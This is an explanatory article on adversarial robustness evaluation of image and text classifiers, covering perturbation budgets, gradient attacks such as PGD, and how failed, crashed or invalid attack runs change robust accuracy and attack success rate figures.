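# Counting Failed Attacks in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations

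## Adversarial attacks and what a failed search shows

An adversarial example is an input to a machine learning model that someone has changed, within stated limits, so that the model gives a wrong output. The best-studied examples are images, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier assign a photograph it used to label correctly to an unrelated class. An adversarial robustness evaluation estimates how vulnerable a model is to such changes. The evaluator runs an attack, which is a search for an adversarial example, on each input in a test set. The attack succeeds on some inputs and fails on others. The evaluator has to decide what a failed search means and how to count it, and the published robustness figure depends partly on that decision.

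Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give a well-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values in a picture of a panda up or down by 0.007, which on the number scale of their classifier, GoogLeNet, is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet classified the altered picture as a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the images and notes this result.

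### The perturbation budget

Without a limit on the changes, the test would be pointless because an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. Evaluators therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attack may make. They measure the size of a change with a norm, and the choice of norm matters. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many values changed.

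CIFAR-10 is a standard test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, with each picture stored as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets the budget for this dataset at 8/255 (about 0.031) under ℓ∞ and at 0.5 under ℓ2. Shifting all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 just fits the ℓ∞ budget, but the change has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Changing a single number by 0.4 fits the ℓ2 budget but is almost thirteen times the ℓ∞ budget. Readers therefore need to know both the norm and ε to interpret a robustness figure.

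The budget also has to be small enough that the right answer stays right. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for such evaluations, point out that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to turn any image into solid grey, at which point no model can do better than guess. In symbols, with f(x) for the class that the model predicts, y for the correct class and δ for the change, the attack looks for a δ such that

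f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

### Searching with gradients

Most of the attacks discussed here assume full access to the model, known as the white-box setting. Classifiers are trained to minimize a loss, a number that rises as the model gives the correct class a lower probability. An attacker with full access can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method computes this gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

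Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps instead. (As used here it climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate, but the name has stuck.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built both their training method and their tests on it. One step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))],

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient with respect to the image, α the step size and Π the projection.

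The search begins either at the original image or at a random point inside the budget. Each round computes the gradient at the current point and moves every pixel value by α. If the result is outside the budget, the projection moves it to the nearest permitted point. Under ℓ∞, the projection clips each value to within ε of its original and to the valid pixel range. Mądry and colleagues used an ε of 8 and steps of 2 on CIFAR-10, both on the scale from 0 to 255. With those settings, a pixel that starts at 100 and whose gradient stays positive goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108.

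Searches usually stop after a fixed number of steps. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps when training on CIFAR-10 and 20 in their hardest test on it. A fixed limit doesn't show whether more steps would have helped. Implementations also differ in which point they test. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) run a 20-step PGD search from the unchanged image and test only the last point. Auto-PGD, a variant from Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), keeps the point with the highest loss so far. If a search enters a region of wrong answers at step 12 and leaves it by step 20, a last-step rule counts the attack as a failure even though it had found an adversarial example.

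PGD is a fixed-budget attack, meaning that the evaluator chooses ε and the attack searches for any error within it. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error and returns the size of that change, called the distance. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) notes that this distance is an upper bound on the true minimum, since a better search might find an error closer to the original input. One set of distances gives results for every budget, because an input is vulnerable at ε whenever the distance found is no greater than ε. An evaluator can get the same information from a fixed-budget attack by repeating it at different values of ε to find the smallest that works, as the benchmark *AttackBench* (2024) does.

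A fixed-budget attack fails when it finds no adversarial example within ε. When a minimum-norm attack fails, it often still finds one, but at a distance larger than the budget of interest. If it finds none, the evaluator has no distance to include in an average.

### The three standard measures

Suppose the test set has n inputs. Evaluators usually report some combination of these figures:

| Measure | In words | In symbols |
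|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of unchanged inputs that the model classifies correctly | (number of inputs with f(x) = y) / n |
| Robust accuracy | Share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change | (number with f(x + δ) = y for every ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) / n |
| Attack success rate | Share of attacked inputs for which the attack found an adversarial example | (number found) / (number attacked) |

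Robust error is one minus robust accuracy. Since "every allowed change" includes no change at all, an input that the model gets wrong without any attack counts against robust accuracy. Attack success rate is defined less consistently. Jung and Szyller divide by the number of inputs that the model initially classified correctly, while Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, use a formula that equals one minus robust accuracy only when clean accuracy is 100%. Papers that report an attack success rate should therefore always state the denominator.

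Robust accuracy is defined over every allowed change, and nobody can try them all. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value under ℓp budgets is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which in practice rules out an exact answer for large models. Evaluators instead publish a measured robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that none of the attacks tried caused it to misclassify.

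For example, suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test images. The evaluator attacks those 900 and finds adversarial examples for 400. Measured robust accuracy is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. The attack success rate is 400 out of 900, or 44.4%.

### Why finding and not finding are unequal

The evidence for the 400 images in that example is stronger than the evidence for the 500 survivors. For each of the 400, the evaluator has an altered image, and anyone can measure its distance from the original and run the model on it once to confirm the wrong answer. This check proves that the model can be fooled on that image, however crude the attack was.

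For each of the 500, the evaluator has a record of the points the search tried. On a CIFAR-10 image with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to 17 values in an 8-bit file (eight steps down, eight up, or unchanged), so the budget allows up to 17³⁰⁷², or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, different images. A PGD attack with 100 steps and 20 random starts visits about 2,000 points. Using the gradient selects far better points than random sampling would, but the search is still local, and its failure alone proves nothing about the points it didn't visit.

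The same asymmetry holds outside images. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, identify it for attacks that paraphrase financial text, where the search runs through a finite list of rewordings. They also derive a condition on how well the list must cover the possible paraphrases for the finite search to agree with their continuous theory. Without some such condition, a failed search shows only that no rewording on the list succeeds.

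A failed search doesn't prove robustness by itself, but it is evidence of robustness to the extent that the search would probably have succeeded if there were something to find. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) recommend asking whether an evaluation would detect adversarial inputs if the model had them. Mądry and colleagues examined this for PGD by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final loss values clustered tightly, without outliers, so they conjectured that attacks relying only on gradients would not do much better, while granting that isolated higher peaks might exist. Their argument is reasonable for the models they examined, but a defence that distorts the gradients (gradient masking) can make the same search useless.

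### The direction of the error

Although a single failed search settles nothing, the asymmetry does fix the direction in which the total can be wrong. Consider an input that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. It has no adversarial example, so no attack, weak or strong, can find one, and the input is bound to be among the survivors. The survivors therefore include every truly robust input, plus any vulnerable ones that the attack missed. Dividing by n gives

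measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + (number of missed vulnerable inputs) / n.

The last term cannot be negative, so measured robust accuracy is at least the true value, and measured robust error is at most the true value. If 20 of the 500 survivors in the example are vulnerable, true robust accuracy is 48%, and the measured 50% is two percentage points too high.

Uesato and colleagues call the corresponding gap in expected loss the model's "obscurity" to a given attack, and it can be large. They re-examined one ImageNet defence, the High-level Guided Denoiser, which kept 75% accuracy under the original style of evaluation. Stronger attacks reduced that to 0%, so the defence had appeared robust only because the earlier attacks missed adversarial examples that existed. Unlike sampling error, this gap does not shrink as the test set grows, so a weak attack run on a million images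 gives a precise overestimate of robustness.

More searching can only lower measured robust accuracy, provided the evaluator keeps every adversarial example already found. One of the models of Mądry and colleagues, trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, scored 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps and one start, but 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. The lower figure is closer to its true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their combination of four attacks, on 49 published deterministic models. Measured robust accuracy was below the originally reported value for all but one, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. For the exception, AutoAttack gave 52.84%, while the original paper reported 52.81% after a search that used much more computation. Even there the lower number is the better estimate, but it is still only an upper bound because, as Salvatore,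 Fort and Ganguli (2026), who rely on AutoAttack themselves, point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, someone may yet discover a more powerful attack. A lower bound requires proof, which certified accuracy provides.

### When the inequality holds

The derivation quietly used three assumptions, and real evaluations break each of them.

Counting failed attacks to measure robustness assumes that every adversarial example found is valid, meaning that it is within the budget, still belongs to its original class, and is truly misclassified. A bug that lets the attack exceed the budget ε will produce invalid examples for robust inputs and can push measured robustness below its true value. Validity is easy to check with image classifiers. With language models, another model often judges whether an attack worked, and that judge makes mistakes. *A Coin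 Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case in which the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for attacks the judge wrongly counted as successful.

The model also has to be deterministic, giving the same output each time for the same input. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised models from RobustBench partly because their decisions can vary from run to run, which changes even the definition of robust accuracy. Suppose a model misclassifies an image at random 5% of the time, whatever the perturbation. An attack that tests 100 points and stops at the first error will "succeed" with a probability above 99%, even though no perturbation makes an error more likely.

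Finally, an input must count as surviving if the model originally classified it correctly and the attack found no adversarial example for it. Suppose that the attack program crashed on 100 of the 500 survivors in the running example. Counting them as survivors leaves measured robust accuracy at 50%, which is higher than the true 48% but still a valid upper bound. Dropping them from the test gives 400 out of 900, or 44.4%. This is below the true figure, so discarding crashed runs out of caution can produce a result that is no longer an upper bound.

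(The inequality holds exactly only for the inputs tested. If they are a random sample of 1,000, an accuracy near 50% carries a further statistical uncertainty of about three points in either direction.)

### Two errors and one ambiguous phrase

The running example now contains two separate mistakes. The search missed 20 vulnerable images, which raised the figure from 48% to 50%. Mishandling 100 crashed runs in the count then lowered it to 44.4%. A stronger attack would fix only the first mistake, and careful bookkeeping would fix only the second. Because the two mistakes can change the figure in opposite directions, they can partly cancel, so a figure close to the truth doesn't show that either step was done correctly.

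Descriptions of the second mistake often misuse the phrase "counting a failure as a success", because the literature uses "success" for both attacks and defences. Carlini and colleagues write of attack success rates, and also of defences that achieve "near-perfect success" against a weak attack. When an attack finds nothing, the attack has failed and the defence has, for the moment, succeeded. Measured robust accuracy conventionally counts that result as a success for the defence, which yields the upper bound derived above. It is an error to count it as a success for the attack. In the example, treating the 100 crashed runs as attack successes would lower measured robust accuracy to 40%.

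From here on, "success" refers only to the attack's success. When an attack returns no adversarial example for an input, for whatever reason, the outcome is a non-found result. A non-found result is a completed failure if the search ran to its end, and an unfinished run if the search crashed, timed out or never started. An input "survives" if the model classifies the original input correctly and none of the attacks tried has produced an adversarial example for it.

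## Counting attack outcomes: which inputs go in the denominator

By the end of an evaluation, each test input belongs to one of four groups. The model may misclassify the unchanged input, which leaves the attack nothing to do. If the model gets the unchanged input right, the attack may find an adversarial example, complete its search without finding one, or fail to finish. Write M, S, F and U for the sizes of these groups (misclassified, successful, failed, unfinished) and N for the size of the whole test set:

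N = M + S + F + U.

Nearly every robustness figure is a fraction made from these numbers. Papers differ in which inputs they put in the denominator and in what they do with U. If every search finished, so that U is zero, the formulas are:

| Figure | Over all inputs | Over initially correct inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Measured robust accuracy | F / N | F / (N − M) |
| Measured robust error | (M + S) / N | S / (N − M) |
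| Attack success rate | S / N | S / (N − M) |

Robust error and attack success rate are equal when computed over initially correct inputs, but when computed over all inputs they differ by M / N, the share of inputs that the model misclassified before any attack.

Clean accuracy, (N − M) / N, connects the two columns:

measured robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate over initially correct inputs).

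A reader who knows the clean accuracy can therefore convert one figure into the other. Without the clean accuracy, an attack success rate over initially correct inputs doesn't determine how often the model is right under attack.

### One run, several percentages

*What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on text models, gives all the counts for one run. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for text, that labels Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative. The attack, DeepWordBug, changes a few characters in a review. The model misclassified 43 of the 200 reviews before any attack. TextAttack skips such inputs, so it attacked the other 157, found adversarial examples for 128 and failed on 29.

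Clean accuracy was therefore 157/200, or 78.5%. The attack success rate was 128/157, or 81.5%, and accuracy under attack was 29/200, or 14.5%. The conversion formula gives the same accuracy under attack, since 0.785 × (1 − 0.815) is about 0.145. Subtracting the attack success rate from 100% gives 18.5%, which overstates robust accuracy by four points because it leaves out the 43 reviews that the model misclassified before the attack.

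These counts allow several other percentages, and most of them have a defensible name:

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| S / (N − M) | 81.5% | Attack success among initially correct inputs |
| S / N | 64.0% | Share of all inputs that the attack turned from right to wrong |
| (M + S) / N | 85.5% | Robust error |
| F / N | 14.5% | Robust accuracy |
| F / (N − M) | 18.5% | Share of initially correct inputs that survived |

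The names don't reliably identify the calculation. TextAttack uses "after-attack accuracy" for the 14.5%. Holistic AI's *Metrics*, a documentation page for another software library, defines "adversarial accuracy" with only the initially correct inputs in the denominator, which would give 18.5% in this run. Two evaluators could therefore test the same model with the same attack and correctly calculate similarly named metrics that differ by four points.

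Definitions of success also vary. Carlini and colleagues note that papers often require the model to classify the original input correctly, but that some accept any altered input whose predicted class differs from the original prediction. Djilani and colleagues use a formula of the latter kind, averaged over all inputs. They sensibly wanted to measure a model's vulnerability to attack separately from its ordinary mistakes, which robust accuracy combines. But their formula still includes inputs that the model got wrong before the attack. The film-review case has only two classes, so an attack that changes the prediction on one of the 43 misread reviews makes the model right, and the formula counts this as a success. The result could be anywhere from 64% to 85.5%, depending on how many of the 43 predictions changed. The effect is less strange on ImageNet, the 1,000-class image dataset that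 Djilani and colleagues used, because a changed wrong answer will usually be another wrong answer. Dividing S by N − M would have measured vulnerability more directly.

Even a careful source can confuse attempted attacks with successful ones. The TextAttack page reports that "the 157 successful attacks" changed 15.5% of the words on average, but 157 is the number of attempted attacks and only 128 succeeded, so the reader can't tell which group the average covers.

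### How the denominator can reverse a ranking

The choice of denominator matters most when two models have different clean accuracies. Croce and Hein ran the same four attacks on every model. In their results, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a measured robust accuracy of 44.04%, while a model by Pang and colleagues (2020) has 80.89% and 43.48%. The first model has slightly higher robust accuracy. However, dividing successful attacks by the number of initially correct inputs gives an attack success rate of 49.5% for the first model and 46.2% for the second, so the second model does better on this measure.

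Misclassifying vulnerable inputs before any attack lowers a model's attack success rate, which makes the model look more robust. Suppose a model has M = 100, S = 400 and F = 500, for an attack success rate of 44.4%. A second model that also misclassifies 200 of those 400 vulnerable inputs without an attack has M = 300, S = 200 and F = 500, so its attack success rate is only 28.6%. Both models have a robust accuracy of 50%, and the second is worse on unchanged inputs. Attack success rate is useful for comparing attacks on one model, where M is fixed. Robust accuracy, reported with clean accuracy, is safer for comparing models.

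### What to do with unfinished runs

Some evaluation programs have no separate category for unfinished runs. TextAttack, for example, documents result types for successful, failed and skipped attacks, but none for a run that broke off. An evaluator using such a program has to record unfinished runs separately. Otherwise those runs, U, will be counted in F or dropped from the test set.

Take a test with N = 1,000, M = 150, S = 350, F = 400 and U = 100. The evaluator can count the 100 unfinished runs as survived, drop them, or count them as broken:

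| Policy | Measured robust accuracy | Attack success rate over initially correct inputs | Assumption about the 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as survived | 500/1,000 = 50% | 350/850 = 41.2% | A completed search would have found nothing on any of them |
| Drop | 400/900 = 44.4% | 350/750 = 46.7% | They would have turned out like the inputs that remain |
| Count as broken | 400/1,000 = 40% | 450/850 = 52.9% | A completed search would have succeeded on every one |

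Counting an input as having survived when the attack crashes keeps measured robust accuracy an upper bound on true robust accuracy, but it makes a model look more robust when the attack software is unreliable. If an attack crashed on all 850 initially correct inputs in a test set of 1,000, measured robust accuracy would be 85%, equal to clean accuracy.

Counting inputs with unfinished runs as broken has the opposite bias. The resulting 40% is a lower bound only on the robust accuracy this attack would have reported if every run had finished. True robust accuracy could still be below 40%, because the 400 inputs on which the attack finished without succeeding may include vulnerable ones that it missed.

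Dropping the unfinished inputs assumes that they resemble the 900 that remain. They can't, because the model initially classified all 100 unfinished inputs correctly but misclassified 150 of the remaining 900. If the crashes struck initially correct inputs at random, the better estimate would multiply the survival rate among finished attacks, 400/750 or 53.3%, by the clean accuracy of 85%. That gives 45.3%, about a point higher than simple dropping.

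The crashes may not be random. Many attacks stop as soon as they find an adversarial example, so easy inputs finish early and a time limit mostly cuts off searches on hard ones. Most of the 100 might then have survived, and the completed result would be closer to 50%. If the program instead ran out of memory on long texts, which give an attacker more words to change, the unfinished inputs might be unusually vulnerable and the completed result closer to 40%. The percentages alone don't distinguish these cases, but the evaluator can often learn something from the logs.

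Rerunning the unfinished searches usually takes less effort than arguing about how to count them. Suppose 70 of the 100 finish on the second attempt, 30 with an adversarial example and 40 without one. Then S = 380, F = 440 and U = 30, and the possible range for the completed attack shrinks from 40–50% to 44–47%. The width of the range is always U / N, so a reader can calculate it from the four counts without knowing which policy the evaluator preferred.

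Before attacking any inputs, the evaluator should run the model once on all N unchanged inputs, which takes little compute and determines M. If the program crashes before this step, the evaluator can't tell whether an input was unfinished or would have been misclassified even without an attack.

### When failures leave the denominator

Two policies each give every model the same score. If an evaluator drops all results where the attack found no adversarial example, only successes remain, and the attack success rate is S / S, or 100% (350 out of 350 in the example above). An attack that found a single adversarial example in 1,000 tries would also score 100%. If the evaluator instead counts every non-found result as broken, robust accuracy is zero, even for a model with no adversarial examples.

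Nobody would publish either calculation so plainly, but a partial version is harder to notice. In it, the evaluator filters the inputs by some earlier result and then reports a percentage of those left.

DEEPSEC is a platform that Ling and colleagues presented in 2019 for comparing attacks and defences. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (Carlini, 2019) reports that it tested defences by attacking an undefended model, keeping the altered images that fooled that model, and replaying them against each defended model. Against PAT, the platform's version of the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, an attack called LLC had a success rate of 39%, while its iterative version, ILLC, had 16.3%. By these figures, LLC was more than twice as effective, although earlier work had shown that ILLC is much stronger.

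The contradiction comes from the different denominators. LLC had fooled the undefended model on only 134 of 1,000 images, and its 39% is a share of those 134, or about 52 images. The 16.3% for ILLC is a share of all 1,000, or 163 images. ILLC therefore produced about three times as many images that fooled the defended model.

LLC's rate can't be corrected to 52/1,000, or 5.2%, because DEEPSEC never tried the other 866 images against PAT, and some might have fooled it. An image that doesn't fool an undefended model seems unlikely to fool a defended one, but the two models make different mistakes, and the defended model may misclassify some of the 866 even without a perturbation. The counts alone allow any rate from 5.2% to 91.8%. LLC would match ILLC if 111 of the 866, about one in eight, fooled PAT. Carlini concludes that the two published numbers are incomparable, and the arithmetic supports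 that, but it doesn't establish which attack would have succeeded more often on equal terms.

The proper comparison runs both attacks on all 1,000 images. Running them on the 134 images alone would also give them the same denominator, but it would favour LLC, because LLC had already succeeded once on each of those images.

Filtering can also make a stronger attacker look weaker. Carlini points out that, in DEEPSEC's results for the MNIST digits, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 succeeds less often than one with a budget of 0.2. This should be impossible, since every change within 0.2 is also within 0.6. Carlini attributes it to the design of the experiment. Filtering alone can produce such a result. Suppose 100 images fool the undefended model at the small budget, and 40 of them also fool the defended one. At the large budget, 900 fool the undefended model, and 270 of them also fool the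 defended one. The success rate falls from 40% to 30%, although the attacker breaks almost seven times as many images.

A better denominator would not have fixed the platform's other faults. It reported a success rate of 30.4% for the fast gradient sign method on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, while Carlini's own implementation reached 66% on the same model. Carlini also ran the platform's version 16 times and got a mean of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If other attacks vary as much, a ten-point difference between two single runs is weak evidence that one attack is stronger.

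#### Subsets that do no harm

Evaluators often test only part of a dataset to save computation. Croce and Hein used 1,000 ImageNet images, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports attacks on 1,024 validation images for each model. If the images are chosen at random, this only adds sampling error, but that error slightly complicates comparisons. Croce and Hein warn that some of the published accuracies they compare with their own came from a subset of the test set, so part of a small difference may be due to chance.

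An attack's success rate on a deliberately chosen subset of inputs can also be informative, if it is reported under its own name. Jung and Szyller mislabelled 1% of a model's training images, choosing ones they expected to lie near the boundary between two classes. After training, they took the images for which the model had learned the wrong label and searched for a small change to each image that would make the model predict the correct label. For a model trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training method, this worked on 91.10% of those images, while the ordinary attack success rate was 36.82%. Jung and Szyller name the two rates differently and define each denominator, which matters because the 91.10% can't be used as a success rate on ordinary test images. They interpret the gap as evidence of failures that standard tests miss. That may be right, but one would also expect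 a large gap from choosing inputs near a boundary and then pushing them back towards their true class.

### Several attacks on the same input

Most serious evaluations run more than one attack, or run the same attack from several random starting points. An input survives only if none of these runs finds a valid adversarial example.

To write this as a formula, let c(x, a) be 1 if the model correctly classifies what attack a returns for input x, and 0 if it doesn't. Include "no change" among the attacks, so that initially misclassified inputs score 0. Then

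measured robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σₓ minₐ c(x, a).

An evaluator takes the minimum over attacks for each input, then averages over inputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-example worst case rather than choosing the single attack with the best overall result.

Robust accuracy can depend on whether attAttack results are combined for each input before or after accuracy is computed. Suppose a model initially classifies all 1,000 test images correctly. Attack A finds adversarial examples only for images 1 to 500, and attack B only for images 501 to 1,000. Robust accuracy is 50% under each attack, so the average and the minimum across attacks are also 50%. Counting an image as robust only if both attacks fail on it gives 0%, because every image has an adversarial example.

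If both attacks had broken the same 500 images, the worst-case accuracy would have been 50%, with the same separate results. In general, if clean accuracy is c and two attacks leave accuracies of a and b, the worst-case accuracy can be anywhere from max(0, a + b − c) to min(a, b). If a paper publishes only one rate per attack, readers can't tell where in this range the result falls. The evaluator can determine it by recording which inputs each attack broke.

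Croce and Hein's AutoAttack uses the worst case per input. Two of its four attacks are forms of Auto-PGD, one with the usual cross-entropy loss and one that aims at particular wrong classes with a different loss. FAB is a minimum-norm attack, and Square Attack makes random changes without using gradients. Their measurements on four CIFAR-10 models, together with a simple average for comparison, show how much depends on the method of combination (all values are robust accuracies in per cent):

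| Model from | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | Average of the four | Worst case per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 46.7 | 44.04 |
| Wang and Zhang (2019) | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 48.8 | 26.93 |
| Xiao and colleagues (2020) | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 43.0 | 18.50 |
| Pang and colleagues (2020), without adversarial training | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 31.3 | 0.00 |

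Averaging across attacks is most misleading when some of them fail badly. FAB left the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' model at 79.28%, the same as its clean accuracy, so the attack failed on every input the model had classified correctly. Including that failure in an average makes the model appear more robust, even though a stronger attack can break it just as easily. The last model has no measured robustness but would still score 31.3% under averaging.

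The strongest single attack comes much closer to the worst case. For the model of Wang and Zhang, that attack is FAB, which gives 29.10%, against 26.93% for the worst case. The difference of 2.17 points represents 217 of the 10,000 test images, on which FAB failed but another attack succeeded. For the model of Mądry and colleagues, the gap is only 0.24 points. Carlini and colleagues also observe that the single worst attack is often close to the per-input worst case in practice. The case for the per-input rule is that it requires no further attack runs and that nobody knows in advance which models will have a large gap.

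DEEPSEC averaged over both attacks and norms. Carlini explains that a robustness of 60% under that method would mean that an attacker who picks a norm at random (ℓ∞ 50% of the time, ℓ2 45% and ℓ0 5%), then picks a random attack for that norm, fails 60% of the time. No real attacker would do this. Taking the worst case across norms is at least coherent, but it measures robustness against an attacker who may use any of them, so the result isn't comparable to a figure for ℓ∞ alone.

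#### Restarts and partial crashes

Restarts follow the same rule. Suppose an evaluator runs PGD 20 times on each of 1,000 images, and each image falls in exactly one of its 20 runs. The attack succeeded in 1,000 of 20,000 runs, or 5%, but it broke 100% of the images. The first figure measures how efficient the attack is and the second how vulnerable the model is. (The same distinction applies to repeated attempts on language models.)

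Restarts help less than their number suggests, because failures tend to fall on the same inputs. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this on a version of Xiao and colleagues' defence, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. They restricted the search to small slices of the space around each image, and compared PGD with a grid search and random sampling. Of the images that at least one method broke, PGD broke 63% with one run, 86% with ten and 91% with twenty. If each run had an independent 63% chance of breaking each of these images, ten runs would have broken more than 99.9% of them. Some images were evidently much harder for PGD than others, which an average over runs would not have shown.

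When several attacks are run on an input and one crashes, the input can still be counted. It goes in S if any attack found a valid adversarial example, regardless of what happened to the others. If no attack found one, the input goes in U if at least one attack didn't finish, and in F only if they all did.

### Rechecking the examples found

So far S has been the number of adversarial examples that the attack program reported. It should be the number that still work when someone tests them outside the program. This test measures the saved input's distance from the original, confirms that its values are in the valid range, and runs the final model on it again.

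Saving an adversarial image as an 8-bit file can undo the attack, because the search usually works with fractional pixel values and the file rounds each one to a whole step. FAB returns points on or very near the boundary between two classes, as Croce and Hein note, so rounding may move such an image back into its correct class. Rounding can also make an image exceed the attack's budget. Some papers use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, which is 7.905 steps on the 0–255 scale, and a pixel that moved by the full budget rounds to 8 steps, or about 0.0314. These effects matter if the evaluator assumes an attacker who must supply ordinary image files, which the evaluator should decide before counting.

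An example that fails the check no longer counts as a success, but its input must stay in the test. If 20 of the 350 examples in the earlier test turn out to be invalid, S falls to 330, and measured robust accuracy, with unfinished runs counted as survived, rises from 50% to 52%. If the attack stopped at one of these false successes, it never used its remaining steps, so that run is unfinished rather than a completed failure. The evaluator should resume it with a correct test for success.

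### Chance errors in randomised models

Some defences add random noise when classifying. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that a fixed set of adversarial examples then makes little sense, because an altered input may fool the model with one random draw and not with the next. Success on each input therefore has to be a probability, and the usual yes-or-no count is the special case where that probability is 0 or 1.

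An attack that stops at the first error can succeed by chance alone against a randomised model, as in the earlier example. Lucas and colleagues note that if the model classifies an input correctly with probability p on each independent query, the probability of k correct answers in a row is pᵏ. Suppose that p is 0.99 for each of 1,000 images and that perturbations have no effect. One query per image gives about 10 errors. An attack that tests one altered image per restart will produce at least one error on about 182 images with 20 restarts, and on about 634 with 100 restarts.

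Reclassifying the 182 saved images that supposedly fooled the model exposes these chance successes, because the model will get only about two of them wrong, as it would with any images. For their tests of randomised defences, Croce and Hein classified the same altered images five times and reported the mean accuracy and its standard deviation. An altered image that fools the model in three of five runs then counts as 0.6 of an error. Measuring the unchanged image in the same way is also useful. If the model gets that image wrong in one run out of five, the perturbation has raised the error rate by 0.4. If several attacks supply candidates for the same input, the evaluator should choose among them with one set of runs and score the choice with another, so that the same chance errors don't affect both the choice and the score.

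Chance errors are arguably worth counting when an attacker can submit the same input many times and needs only one wrong answer. Lucas and colleagues call the advantage of repeated attempts the "Nag Factor" and measured it on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. As the number of attempts grew, the randomised version's accuracy fell below that of an otherwise identical version with fixed noise, even with 100 copies per vote. Against such an attacker, the 182 images in the example above are real losses. But submitting the original images 20 times would have caused just as many losses, so the evaluation needs that baseline to show whether the search added any.

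Lucas and colleagues recommend that designers of randomised defences also test a version with the random seed fixed. Each altered image then has one definite outcome, and the four counts work as they do for any other model. However, fixing the seed creates a different model. They tried it on DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to clean it up before classification. Under the same PGD-type attack, robust accuracy was 88% for the original, 83% for a version that alternated between two noise patterns, and 67% for one with a single fixed pattern. They reasonably conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning step. The 21-point difference between the original and the single-pattern version is harder to interpret, since the changing noise may have protected the images or may only have made the attack's search less effective.

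## Average perturbation size when some searches fail

Success rates and robust accuracy depend only on whether an attack succeeded on each input. Many papers also report the size of the perturbation the attack needed, usually as an average. A failed search gives no perturbation size, and the average can change a lot depending on what value the evaluator uses instead.

These averages come mostly from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that causes an error. Carlini and Wagner (2017) built one of the best-known in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It minimizes the size of the change plus a constant c times a loss, which falls to zero once the model gives the wrong answer that the attacker wants. A small c favours small changes and a large c favours errors. The code that Carlini (2016) published as *l2_attack.py* starts with c at 0.001 and takes up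 to 10,000 gradient steps. If no step produces the wrong answer, it tries again with c ten times larger. Once it succeeds, it tries smaller values of c to reduce the distance. It stops after nine rounds, and if all of them have failed, the last with c = 100,000, there is no distance to report.

### What software stores for a failure

In Foolbox, a widely used library of attacks, a failed attack returns no image (the Python value None) and an infinite distance, according to the *FAQ* for version 2.3. If the model already misclassifies the unchanged input, Foolbox skips the attack and returns that input with a distance of 0.

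Both values make sense, but a single infinite distance among 1,000 makes an ordinary mean infinite. The evaluator therefore has to handle failures another way, and the easiest is to leave them out.

Carlini's code makes failures less visible. Before the search begins, it sets the best result so far to a placeholder, with a squared distance of 10¹⁰ and an image of all zeros. It overwrites both whenever it finds a closer adversarial example. At the end it returns only the image, without the distance or any sign of whether the search succeeded. After a failure, the evaluator therefore receives the image of zeros, which is uniform mid-grey because pixel values in this code run from −0.5 to 0.5.

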